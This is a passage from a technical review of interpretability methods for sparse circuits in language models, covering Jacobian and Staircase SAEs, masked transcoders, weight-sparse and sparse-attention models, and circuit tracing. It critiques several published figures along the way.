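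Their main test model is the 216,000-parameter transformer mentioned earlier, which predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Each ordinary dictionary has 512 latents, so a pair of dictionaries has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections. Even at this size, scoring one pair took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 machine.

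### Ranking the connections

The benchmark first ranks all the connections by importance, using a method called integrated gradients. A Jacobian entry is the slope at the latents' actual values. Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight path from zero to those values, then multiply by the input latent's value. If s is the list of input latents and f(s) is the value of one output latent, the contribution of input latent j is

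a_j = s_j ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂s_j)(ts) dt.

If f is continuous, the contributions of all the input latents add up to f(s) − f(0), the change in the output latent when the inputs go from zero to their actual values.

Averaging the slope over a range of inputs helps when a function has levelled off. Suppose an output latent equals its input up to a value of 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 3 the slope is zero, so the Jacobian shows no connection. The average slope from 0 to 3 is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe the same failure in methods that score parts of a model by a single gradient.

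Fillingham and colleagues approximated the integral with five points along the path, using latents sampled at 576 points in the training text. They ranked each connection by the root mean square of its contributions. A second random sample gave nearly identical scores. The ranking favours connections that matter often, because a contribution of 1 at a single sampled point counts about as much as a contribution of 0.04 at all 576.

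Integrated gradients, like the Jacobian, probably miss the jump that occurs when an output latent enters the top k. If the latent jumps from zero to 2, its slope is finite on both sides of the jump, so integrating the slope leaves the jump out. If f includes the output SAE's TopK, as the description of the method suggests, the ranking understates connections that mainly determine whether an output latent is active.

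A better ranking might also find smaller circuits in the same dictionaries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding circuits in several language models. The best were attribution methods, which include integrated gradients, and methods that learn a mask of what to keep. An interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, found learned masks over SAE latents significantly more effective than thresholds on integrated gradients. A poor SCALAR score can therefore come from a poor ranking as well as from dense connections.

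### Cutting them and measuring the damage

Fillingham and colleagues then keep the n highest-ranked connections and cut the rest. To compute each output latent, they zero the input latents that are not connected to it, decode the others, run the intervening part of the model, and encode the result. They keep only that output latent's value from each run. Finally, they decode all the output latents and run the rest of the model to get its prediction.

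They then compare this prediction with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. They average it over 50 prompts and repeat the measurement for 35 values of n between 1 and 262,144. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of divergence against n, so lower is better. For an ordinary pair of dictionaries, dividing the score by 262,144 gives the average divergence over n. At layer 2, for example, the TopK pair's score of 156,900 corresponds to an average of 0.60.

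The area depends little on circuits small enough to read, because the scale for n is linear. Circuits with up to 1,024 connections take up 0.4% of the scale, while those with more than 131,072 take up half. If one pair of dictionaries needed 500 connections to recover most of the model's predictions and another needed 5,000, their areas might differ by only a few percent. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) distinguishes the area under such a curve from the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target, such as 85% of the model's performance. The size of that circuit seems closer to what someone interpreting the model needs.

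### JSAEs against ordinary SAEs

The table shows the scores for pairs of dictionaries around each MLP. For JSAEs, Fillingham and colleagues report the non-zero Jacobian coefficient with the best score at each layer.

| Layer | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 134,700 | 153,600 | 14.1% worse |
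| Sum | 348,080 | 343,960 | 8.54% better |

The published total of 8.54% is wrong, because the sums in the last row differ by only 1.2%. The paper prints the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000, and adding the printed numbers without their units gives exactly 8.54%. This gives layers 0 and 1 ten times too much weight relative to the other two, so the large gain at layer 1 outweighs the loss at layer 3. The abstract also contains the 8.54% figure, and Fillingham and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction.

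Someone using the method could legitimately get a similar figure by leaving out the penalty at layers 0 and 3, where it hurts, and keeping the TopK SAEs there. The sum would then be 319,180, an improvement of 8.3%. That is a reasonable estimate of what the penalty can offer when tuned layer by layer, but the published figure is supposed to measure something else, and the two numbers are close by coincidence.

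Even the 1.2% total change may be noise. Each of the larger scores has a stated uncertainty of 4 to 5%. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total change is about 3.7 percentage points, three times the change. The gain at layer 1 is much larger than its uncertainty, but the gain at layer 2 is 9.6% with an uncertainty of about 5 points, not the 0.5 the paper states. Using the same prompts for both methods might reduce these errors somewhat. But the comparison favors the JSAEs, because each of their scores is the best of twelve, while each TopK SAE score comes from a single attempt.

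### Sparsity bought with reconstruction error

The SCALAR score depends on the quality of the dictionaries as well as their connections. Even with every connection in place, the model runs on reconstructed activations, so its predictions differ from the original model's. To separate the two effects, Fillingham and colleagues also measured how far the cuts move the predictions from those of the model with the SAEs in place and no connections cut.

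The two measures conflict sharply at layer 2. The coefficients here are on the scale used by Fillingham and colleagues, without the division by k².

| Jacobian coefficient | Area against the original model | Area against the reconstructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156,900 | 102,700 |
| 0.0033 | 141,600 | 70,700 |
| 0.0039 | 200,900 | 58,200 |
| 0.0056 | 279,800 | 18,400 |
| 0.01 | 402,700 | 9,500 |

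Raising the coefficient from zero to 0.01 reduces the area against the reconstructed model by 91%, so almost all the connections can be removed with little effect on that model. But it also makes the area against the original model more than two and a half times as large. At 0.01, the average divergence is about 0.04 from the reconstructed model and 1.54 from the original, so most of the divergence from the original must have arisen before any connections were cut.

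Suppose the output dictionary reconstructs the same vector on every token, whatever the MLP does. Cutting connections would then change nothing, and the area against the reconstructed model would be zero, a perfect score, but only because the dictionary no longer carried any information. A strong Jacobian penalty pushes the dictionaries partway toward this extreme. Threshold counts cannot detect this problem either.

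The penalty seems to produce some real sparsity at moderate settings. With a coefficient of 0.0033 at layer 2, the area falls by 10% against the original model and by 31% against the reconstructed one. At layer 1, the best coefficient lowers the two areas by 24.5% and 48%. But the useful range is narrow. Raising the coefficient at layer 2 from 0.0033 to 0.0039 increases the area against the original model by 42%, which makes it worse than with no penalty.

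Reconstruction error alone cannot explain the failure at layer 3, where all twelve non-zero coefficients gave a larger area than a coefficient of zero did, even against the reconstructed model. The smallest of the twelve areas was 56,300, compared with 38,600 for TopK SAEs. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to each token separately, while SCALAR keeps the same n connections for all tokens. If each token uses only a few connections but different tokens use different ones, the penalty will be low but the circuit for the whole text will still be large.

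The result for layer 0 deserves little weight. For the TopK pair, the area is 980 when measured against the original model but 8,510 against the reconstructed one. If both numbers are right, the cut models are much closer to the original model than to the reconstructed one, which is hard to reconcile with the curve ending at the reconstructed model. The published 602% depends on the 980 figure.

The same trade-off appears with other penalties. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* kept only the strongest feature at each neuron on each token and measured how much of the full reconstruction's performance survived. In a small model trained on children's stories, the paper's penalty on interactions raised this share from 10% to 63%. With a penalty five times stronger, the full reconstruction at the layer examined kept only half its original fidelity. This share can therefore look good while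 the full reconstruction gets worse.

### Staircase SAEs

As an alternative to changing the training loss, Fillingham and colleagues also propose making later dictionaries reuse latents from earlier ones. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared SAE features in adjacent layers and found that many hardly change. Separately trained dictionaries may split such a feature inconsistently, as described earlier, but a shared latent lets a single connection carry it forward.

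In a Staircase SAE, the first dictionary has a block of 512 latents. The second has the same block plus 512 new latents, the third has both of these blocks plus another 512, and so on. The dictionaries share their encoder and decoder weights, so they have only about 1.5% more parameters in total than separate SAEs with 512 latents each. Each layer has its own offsets, so it can switch off an inherited latent with a large negative offset.

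Training has to adjust each shared block for all the layers that use it. When Fillingham and colleagues let each layer train only its own new block, the later layers made little use of the inherited latents, and reconstruction was worse than with ordinary SAEs. The fully shared version reconstructed better than ordinary SAEs with about the same number of parameters.

Unlike the Jacobian penalty, this design needs no derivative of the layer in between, so it also works across whole transformer blocks, including attention. But its larger dictionaries have more possible connections. Around the last transformer block, the Staircase pair has 2,048 input latents and 2,560 output latents, which gives it 20 times as many possible connections as a TopK pair. Fillingham and colleagues report the area as an absolute score and the area divided by the number of possible connections as a relative score.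 The division doesn't change how JSAEs compare with TopK SAEs, because both have the same number of latents.

The choice reverses the result for Staircase SAEs. The table compares them with TopK SAEs in the toy model, and positive numbers mean that Staircase SAEs did better. The published totals contain the same mistake as the JSAE total, so the corrected figures add the scores with their proper units.

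| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with its skip connection, relative | +59.7% | +52% |
| MLP with its skip connection, absolute | +19.2% | +3% |
| whole transformer block, relative | +63.2% | +72% |
| whole transformer block, absolute | −29.5% | −64% |

Most of the relative improvement comes from the division. Around the MLPs, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so the Staircase pair would score 50% better even if the two curves were identical. The corrected result is 52%. Around the transformer blocks, equal areas would give a 77% improvement, but the Staircase SAEs improve by only 72%.

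The relative score also has a flaw that favours Staircase SAEs. All the toy model's curves stop at 262,144 connections, which is every possible connection for a TopK pair but only 5% of them for the Staircase pair around the last transformer block. The score still divides the area under each curve by the number of possible connections, as if the missing 95% of the Staircase curve had no area under it. The divergence there cannot be zero, because reconstruction error remains even when nothing is cut. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring circuits at fixed proportions of all the connections, from 0.1% to 100%.

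Fillingham and colleagues point out problems with both scores. Doubling the size of both dictionaries with latents that are never active would quadruple the number of possible connections and improve the relative score by 75%, without changing the model's behaviour. The absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. It still seems more relevant to someone reading the graph, since possible connections that the circuit doesn't use don't make the graph harder to read. On the absolute score, the advantage of Staircase SAEs around the MLPs comes entirely from layer 0, and they were slightly worse at the other three layers.

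A fairer test would compare dictionaries of similar size. Fillingham and colleagues already trained TopK SAEs with 2,560 latents to compare reconstruction, so scoring those with SCALAR would help separate the effect of sharing latents from the effect of having more latents.

Other evidence on sharing is discouraging but indirect. Kaneko and colleagues trained dictionaries with one encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. They measured the share of each latent's weight to the next layer's latents that went to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 small, this share was 18.5% with the common encoder and 24.5% with separate TopK SAEs. The common encoder did worst on this measure in all eight models tested, and on average it also preserved the models' predictions worst. However, their design gives later layers no new latents, so a Staircase SAE might avoid the problem.

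### GPT-2 small and the readability of the latents

Fillingham and colleagues repeated the Staircase comparison around three MLPs in GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents in an ordinary dictionary. Staircase SAEs had a 38.7% better relative score and a 22.6% worse absolute score. These totals are correct because all the scores have the same units. But the Staircase pairs again have twice as many possible connections, so equal areas would have given a 50% relative improvement. The published improvement is smaller because the Staircase curve was worse than the TopK curve at all three layers.

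This experiment is also much coarser than the first. It used three prompts and measured the divergence at 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 connections. A TopK pair has about 600 million possible connections, so the largest circuit kept fewer than 0.2% of them. The interval between the last two measurements makes up 99% of the range, so each score is roughly the average of the divergences at those two points. Depending on the layer, the scores were between 6 and 8 for TopK SAEs and between 6 and 10 for Staircase SAEs. Divergences of this size mean that the cut model's predictions have little in common with the original's, so over much of the range the experiment compares two circuits that both fail to reproduce the original model's predictions.

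This experiment did not include JSAEs, and nobody appears to have published SCALAR scores for them on any model larger than the Shakespeare one. The original experiments on Pythia models did not test how cutting connections affected the predictions.

Fillingham and colleagues ran a blinded comparison at layer 7 of GPT-2 small to check whether sharing made the latents harder to understand, using 1,000 latents from each kind of SAE. Human evaluators preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. A difference of six is well within chance, and a sample this large would probably have revealed a large difference. However, the evaluators compared individual latents, so the result does not show whether the connections between Staircase latents are easier to read.

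## Building in a fixed set of connections

In the SCALAR tests, connections were cut after the dictionaries were trained, so the latents could not adapt to the cuts. The alternative is to decide during training which latents may connect. Jacob Drori tried this in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025). Each latent can read from only a limited set of earlier latents, which is learned during training and is the same for every token.

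### Virtual weights and the mask

Drori trained two dictionaries at each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. One is an SAE on the attention layer's output. The other is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read at one layer and help to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Everything the dictionaries predict goes into the residual stream, which is a running sum, so a later latent's score is approximately a weighted sum of earlier latents' values:

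score_i ≈ Σⱼ V_ij s_j, with V_ij = e_i · d_j.

Here s_j is the value of earlier latent j, d_j is its decoder direction, and e_i is the encoder direction of later latent i. V_ij is the virtual weight from latent j to latent i. If V_ij is 0.5 and latent j has value 4, latent j adds 2 to latent i's score. The formula leaves out constant offsets and whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

Unlike a Jacobian entry, which is a slope at one point, a virtual weight does not depend on the input. The transcoder's latents replace the MLP, so the only nonlinear step between one latent and the next is the later latent's activation function. A signal on its way to an attention SAE first passes through the attention layer, so Drori copies the attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model and treats them as fixed numbers. The remaining computation is linear, and each attention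 head gets its own table of virtual weights.

By default, nearly all virtual weights are nonzero. Drori therefore multiplies each one by a mask entry M_ij, which is 1 if the connection exists and 0 if it doesn't. The mask penalty is in effect a count of the connections, which, as noted earlier, gives no useful gradient.

The usual way around this is a straight-through estimator. Each mask entry is set by an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function maps to a smooth value between 0 and 1. The entry is 1 if that value exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model computes its outputs with the hard 0 or 1, but the training software calculates gradients as if the mask were the smooth value. A connection with a smooth value of 0.52 is on, and a training step that lowers the value to 0.49 switches it off. The gradient only approximates the effect of switching, but a connection that is off still receives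 one whenever its input latent is active, so training can switch it back on if it proves useful to the later latent.

### Two passes and four losses

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, every dictionary reads the model's real activations. In the masked pass, each latent instead computes its score from the earlier latents on its list, using the values that those latents took in the same pass. The loss then combines four terms:

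1. the reconstruction error in the ordinary pass
2. the reconstruction error in the masked pass
3. a faithfulness term, meant to keep the masked computation close to the original model's
4. the mask penalty

The second and fourth terms alone would express the aim of accurate reconstruction with few connections, but Drori gives two reasons for including the others. First, errors in the early layers corrupt the inputs of later ones, so training on the masked pass alone would probably be unstable. Second, the masked pass is nearly a model in its own right, so it could learn to produce the right activations through a different computation. Dictionaries that read real activations and have only one hidden layer are much less able to do that.

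The masked pass still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so the method doesn't explain why one token attends to another. Every latent also receives an unmasked input directly from the residual stream as it enters the first layer, where the stream holds little more than the token's identity. A latent that responds to a particular word could therefore work without any counted connections, so the connection counts make the model look somewhat sparser than it is.

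### Fixed and token-dependent connections

Drori's mask sets connections to exactly zero, so the remaining connections can be counted without choosing a threshold, and rescaling the activations doesn't change the count. The Jacobian penalty instead leaves many small values. The same mask also applies to all text, whereas the large entries of a Jacobian may belong to different latents on each token.

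Suppose one output latent responds to names of months, and the earlier dictionary has a separate latent for each month. Another output latent responds to the opening of a formal letter and adds up four inputs that are always active together. All connections have a strength of 0.5.

| Output latent | Connections in use on one token | Sum of Jacobian entries on that token | Connections over all text |
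|---|---|---|---|
| names of months | 1 | 0.5 | 12 |
| formal letters | 4 | 2 | 4 |

On tokens where the output latent is active, the Jacobian penalty is four times higher for the letter latent than for the month latent. The mask penalty is three times higher for the month latent. If the mask allowed only four connections, the month latent could not detect eight of the months unless the earlier dictionary learned a general "month" latent instead.

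The two methods also treat inhibition differently. In the earlier example, an input latent for "short" keeps the output latent for "starts with S" switched off, which adds nothing to the Jacobian penalty. In a masked dictionary, removing that connection could switch the output latent on and make the reconstruction worse. Training would then favor keeping the connection, which adds to the mask penalty.

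The full list of a latent's inputs matters for describing what it does in general, and only the mask keeps that list short. But the mask is a much stricter constraint, and Drori doesn't claim that it is the correct one.

### What happened on Pythia-70m

The dictionaries had 4,096 latents each, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and were trained on 200 million tokens from the Pile. Drori varied the weight of the mask penalty and measured the fraction of the activations' variance left unexplained. This error fell as the median number of connections per latent rose, but it levelled off above the error of ordinary dictionaries because errors build up from layer to layer in the masked pass, even when every connection is on.

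Drori then examined a run with about 100 connections per latent, taking the first few live latents in several dictionaries to avoid cherry-picking. One latent responded to biographies, especially passages about education, and some latents further upstream responded to words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections made no sense. For example, a latent for tokens that follow a "y" had a strong input from a latent for tokens that follow words such as "digital" and "visual".

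Many latents died during training, which probably explains part of the poor reconstruction. About as many died in the ordinary pass as in dictionaries trained without any of the new methods, so the mask is unlikely to be the main cause. But more latents were dead in the masked pass, which suggests another problem specific to sparse connections.

Drori wrote "I have not updated much either way" about whether the approach is viable, and this seems right. The experiment shows that such dictionaries can be trained, but Drori doubted that their connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs, and had not compared the two. Drori expected clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections per latent.

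### The "animal" problem and the cost in memory

One latent in the examined run responded to capitalized words after "of". It had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. A single latent for "of" would have worked better. Drori compares this to a latent that depends on whether a text mentions an animal, but has to take its input from separate latents for "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others.

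The mask penalty should favour a single "animal" latent, since the penalty is smaller for one connection than for hundreds. The reconstruction terms favour a more specific latent, because it describes an elephant more accurately. Drori cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the Local Interaction Basis, that this conflict may be basic to SAEs. The model may use the general direction in one computation and the specific one in another, so we would want latents for both. But if the "elephant" direction already contains the "animal" direction, activating both latents adds the animal part twice and makes the reconstruction worse.

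Drori suggests either using Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers have found to reduce feature splitting, or grouping related latents by hand after training. Grouping makes a graph easier to read, but it doesn't find the general direction that the model uses.

Memory is the other obstacle. A mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 latents has about 17 million entries, and the twelve dictionaries form roughly 60 pairs, so a model with 70 million parameters needs about a billion mask entries. A 24-layer model with dictionaries of 32,768 latents would need about 1.2 trillion.

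Drori proposes training without masks at first, then keeping a shortlist of perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per latent, chosen by how often latents are active together. This would cut the number of entries from 1.2 trillion to about 1.6 billion. But it would also discard the inhibitory connections that the mask could otherwise preserve, because a latent that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

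In a later comment, Drori suggests computing virtual weights only between latents that are active in the ordinary pass, a shortcut much like the one in JSAEs. The masked pass would then no longer determine which latents are active. As a compromise, it could compute virtual weights for 100 times as many later latents and select the active ones from that larger set. The numbers behind the mask entries would still take up memory, so this shortcut works best with a shortlist.

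### Training the model itself with few weights

A more drastic option is to train a new model whose own weights are sparse instead of explaining an existing dense one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for small models of Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the neurons and channels themselves can serve as the units of explanation, without a dictionary.

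In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes JSAEs as another way to get sparse connections. Gao says the advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the interactions really are sparse. The drawback is that models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

To find the circuit for a task, the OpenAI team learned a mask over the model's nodes with a method similar to Drori's. They fixed every removed node at its average activation and looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss.

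The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and the sign of another indicates whether the quote is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the position where the string ends. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have been able to trace the circuit without choosing the task first.

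Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all previous tokens. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. This happened in the complete model, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit is, because the pruning did not optimize for such predictions.

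### Small circuits that may be wrong

Drori repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories, and reported the results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four tests suggested that some of them did not describe what the model was doing:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for circuits that continue "when Leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
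- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for computing this pattern and attended equally to all tokens. It worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original.
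- **Wrong generalization.** In sentences with two people of opposite genders, the correct pronoun matches the first person, but a circuit can also get it right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of these found only the second rule. When both people had the same gender, such circuits failed, while the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%.

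The nonsense task is especially worrying because the model presumably had no mechanism for it. The search seems to have built a mechanism from parts that serve other purposes. Drori also found that pruning shrinks the residual stream, which the final normalization then scales back up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than in the original model. Preventing this made the circuits much larger. It also improved generalization to same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

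These results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful while adding around 100 nodes to the one for the pronoun task. A test on the complete model also supports the bracket circuit. Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results have little bearing on sparse training itself. One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary switches back on whichever discarded nodes would do the most damage.

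The masked transcoders are less prone to this problem. Their mask has to preserve activations throughout the model on ordinary text, which is much harder to do by accident than getting one word right on one task. They could still learn a different route from the model's, so Drori included the faithfulness term.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights instead of pruned circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that identifies those tokens. To pass, the rule must cover no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. They then repeat the test on ten new samples of text.

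| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The gap between the sparse and dense models is large, but most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. A rule also identifies only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

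Removing weights from a finished model doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but the circuits for recognizing classes of images became slightly larger at the same fidelity. The benefit may depend on training the model under the constraint.

### Making attention sparse after training

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) makes attention sparse in an already trained model by adding a gate to every pair of tokens in each attention head. The gate's probability of opening depends on the same two vectors the head already compares to set its attention. A closed gate sets the pair's attention to exactly zero, which ordinary attention weights never quite reach. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the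 prediction loss near a chosen target.

In GPT-2, 0.22% of the attention connections remained, and the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, raising perplexity by about 5%. On the 512-token texts used for training OLMo, that is one or two connections per token in each head. The removed connections are exactly zero, as with Drori's, but the connections depend on the token, as in a JSAE.

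The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, Draye and colleagues needed 9 attention heads to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across four tests on the two models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections, so the "up to 100×" in the abstract is the best case. The researchers tried replacing the removed parts with both zeros and averages and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, and Drori's results are a reason for some caution about that choice. The circuits were also found in the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original even though it performs about as well.

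Sparse attention might help extend JSAEs to attention layers. By the earlier calculation, the Jacobian across one attention layer has about 540 million entries for a text of 1,024 tokens. If only 0.22% of the connections in each of GPT-2's twelve heads were active at that length, at most about 14 million entries would remain. Nobody appears to have tried combining JSAEs with sparse attention.

### Training latents to predict the next layer's

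The sparse-to-sparse method of Kaneko and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and uses no mask. In the first phase, a transcoder at each layer learns to predict the next layer's residual stream from 64 active latents. The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the last layer. In this phase, each transcoder's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, and training reduces the difference between the resulting latents and those computed from the real activations.

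In GPT-2 small, each latent's five strongest connections to the next layer carried 49.5% of its total weight to that layer, compared with 24.5% for ordinary TopK SAEs. In GPT-2 Large, a control that had the same extra training but kept the dense target reached 31.4%, compared with 54.5% for the full method. The sparse target therefore seems to be responsible for the gain, and it reduced reconstruction accuracy very little. But the measure covers only a latent's outgoing connections, so a later latent could still have many inputs. Drori's mask addresses this problem.

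Another control shows that a method can concentrate its weights and still approximate the model poorly. Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct table of weights from one layer's latents to the next, without passing through the residual stream. Its five strongest targets received 76.6% of the weight, the highest share of any method tested. But it predicted the next layer's scores slightly worse than copying the residual stream forward, and it disturbed the model's output almost four times as much as the full method.

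The strongest connections also appear to mostly copy features. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest targets, and another compared the descriptions and judged that 72% of the pairs expressed the same concept, versus 48% for a competing type of SAE. Such connections help trace a feature through the model but reveal little about how the model combines features. Each transcoder also reads only one token's vector, so its prediction cannot use information that attention brings in from other tokens at that layer.

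*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* more directly addresses how features combine, by penalizing the input that each MLP neuron receives from every latent except the strongest. In a small story model, the strongest latent's average share of that input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This share affects whether the effects of several latents add up, because two latents can interact inside an MLP only through neurons that both of them drive. If only one latent drove each neuron, all the product terms would vanish, but at 60% considerable overlap remains. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92%, but even a penalty weaker than that caused the loss of fidelity described earlier.

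## How the method compares with transcoder-based circuit tracing

Circuit tracing with transcoders is also based on virtual weights, and researchers have applied it to much larger models than they have JSAEs. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, so that a simple multiplication gives the strength of a connection, but it doesn't try to reduce the number of connections.

For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

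z = ReLU(Ex + b), and then ŷ = Dz + c.

A transcoder has the same formula as an SAE with ReLU in place of TopK, but training compares ŷ with the MLP's output instead of with x. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda add a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which keeps most of them at zero. The transcoder is an MLP much wider than the original, and its hidden neurons are the latents.

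### Moving the non-linearity into the latents

With the transcoder in place, the only nonlinear step in the MLP layer is each latent's own ReLU. As in the masked dictionaries described earlier, latent j therefore contributes

z_j (d_j · e_i)

to the score of later latent i on the same token. The value z_j depends on the token, but the virtual weight in brackets, the product of a decoder and an encoder direction, does not.

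For example, let the stream have three dimensions, and let two earlier latents have the decoder directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). If a later latent has the encoder direction (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the virtual weights are 0.6 and 0.1. With an offset of −0.8, the later latent behaves as follows on three tokens:

| Token | Values of the earlier latents | Contributions | Score including offset | Value of the later latent |
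|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 1.8 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 and 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 and 4 | 0 and 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The weights are the same on every row, whereas in the earlier JSAE example three of the four connections vanished when one neuron switched off.

Dunefsky and colleagues use a latent for Polish surnames to show why this matters. An experiment on one prompt may show that this latent activates an output latent, but not whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another prompt. With the virtual weights, a researcher can see all the input latents that could activate the output latent at once.

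To test how much such weights reveal, the researchers tried to work out what some latents in GPT-2 small respond to using only weights and activations, without seeing the input text. For latents in the first layer, they multiplied each one's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the tokens that would activate it most directly. One latent in a later layer received input from latents for semicolons at the current position, and from latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the text that activates it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for a JSAE.

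### From one latent to a whole prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, extended the approach with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Each latent in a CLT has a separate decoder direction for every MLP whose output it helps to predict. The prediction for each MLP is the sum of the contributions from all latents in its layer and earlier layers.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with first-layer latents that write to all later layers. A JSAE at each layer would presumably show the chain as a series of copying connections, like most of the strongest published JSAE pairs.

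Replacing every MLP at once is a demanding test. In an 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million latents predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more accurate substitute in two steps:

1. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization at the original model's values, as in the masked dictionaries.
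2. They add to each reconstructed MLP output whatever the CLT got wrong, as a constant called an error node.

The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

An attribution graph describes this substitute. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight is the earlier node's value times its total linear effect on the later node's score, both through attention heads and directly along the stream. The effect through a head also depends on how strongly the later position attends to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues also compute these effects with a Jacobian, but they freeze everything that would make it vary, so the weights of the edges into a latent add up to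 its score.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information had determined where the model attended. A JSAE would not explain this either, because it doesn't cover attention.

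Circuit tracing also can't go back past error nodes, because they have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Even on ordinary text, the largest CLT for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22% with 235 latents active per token.

### Pruning, grouping and interference

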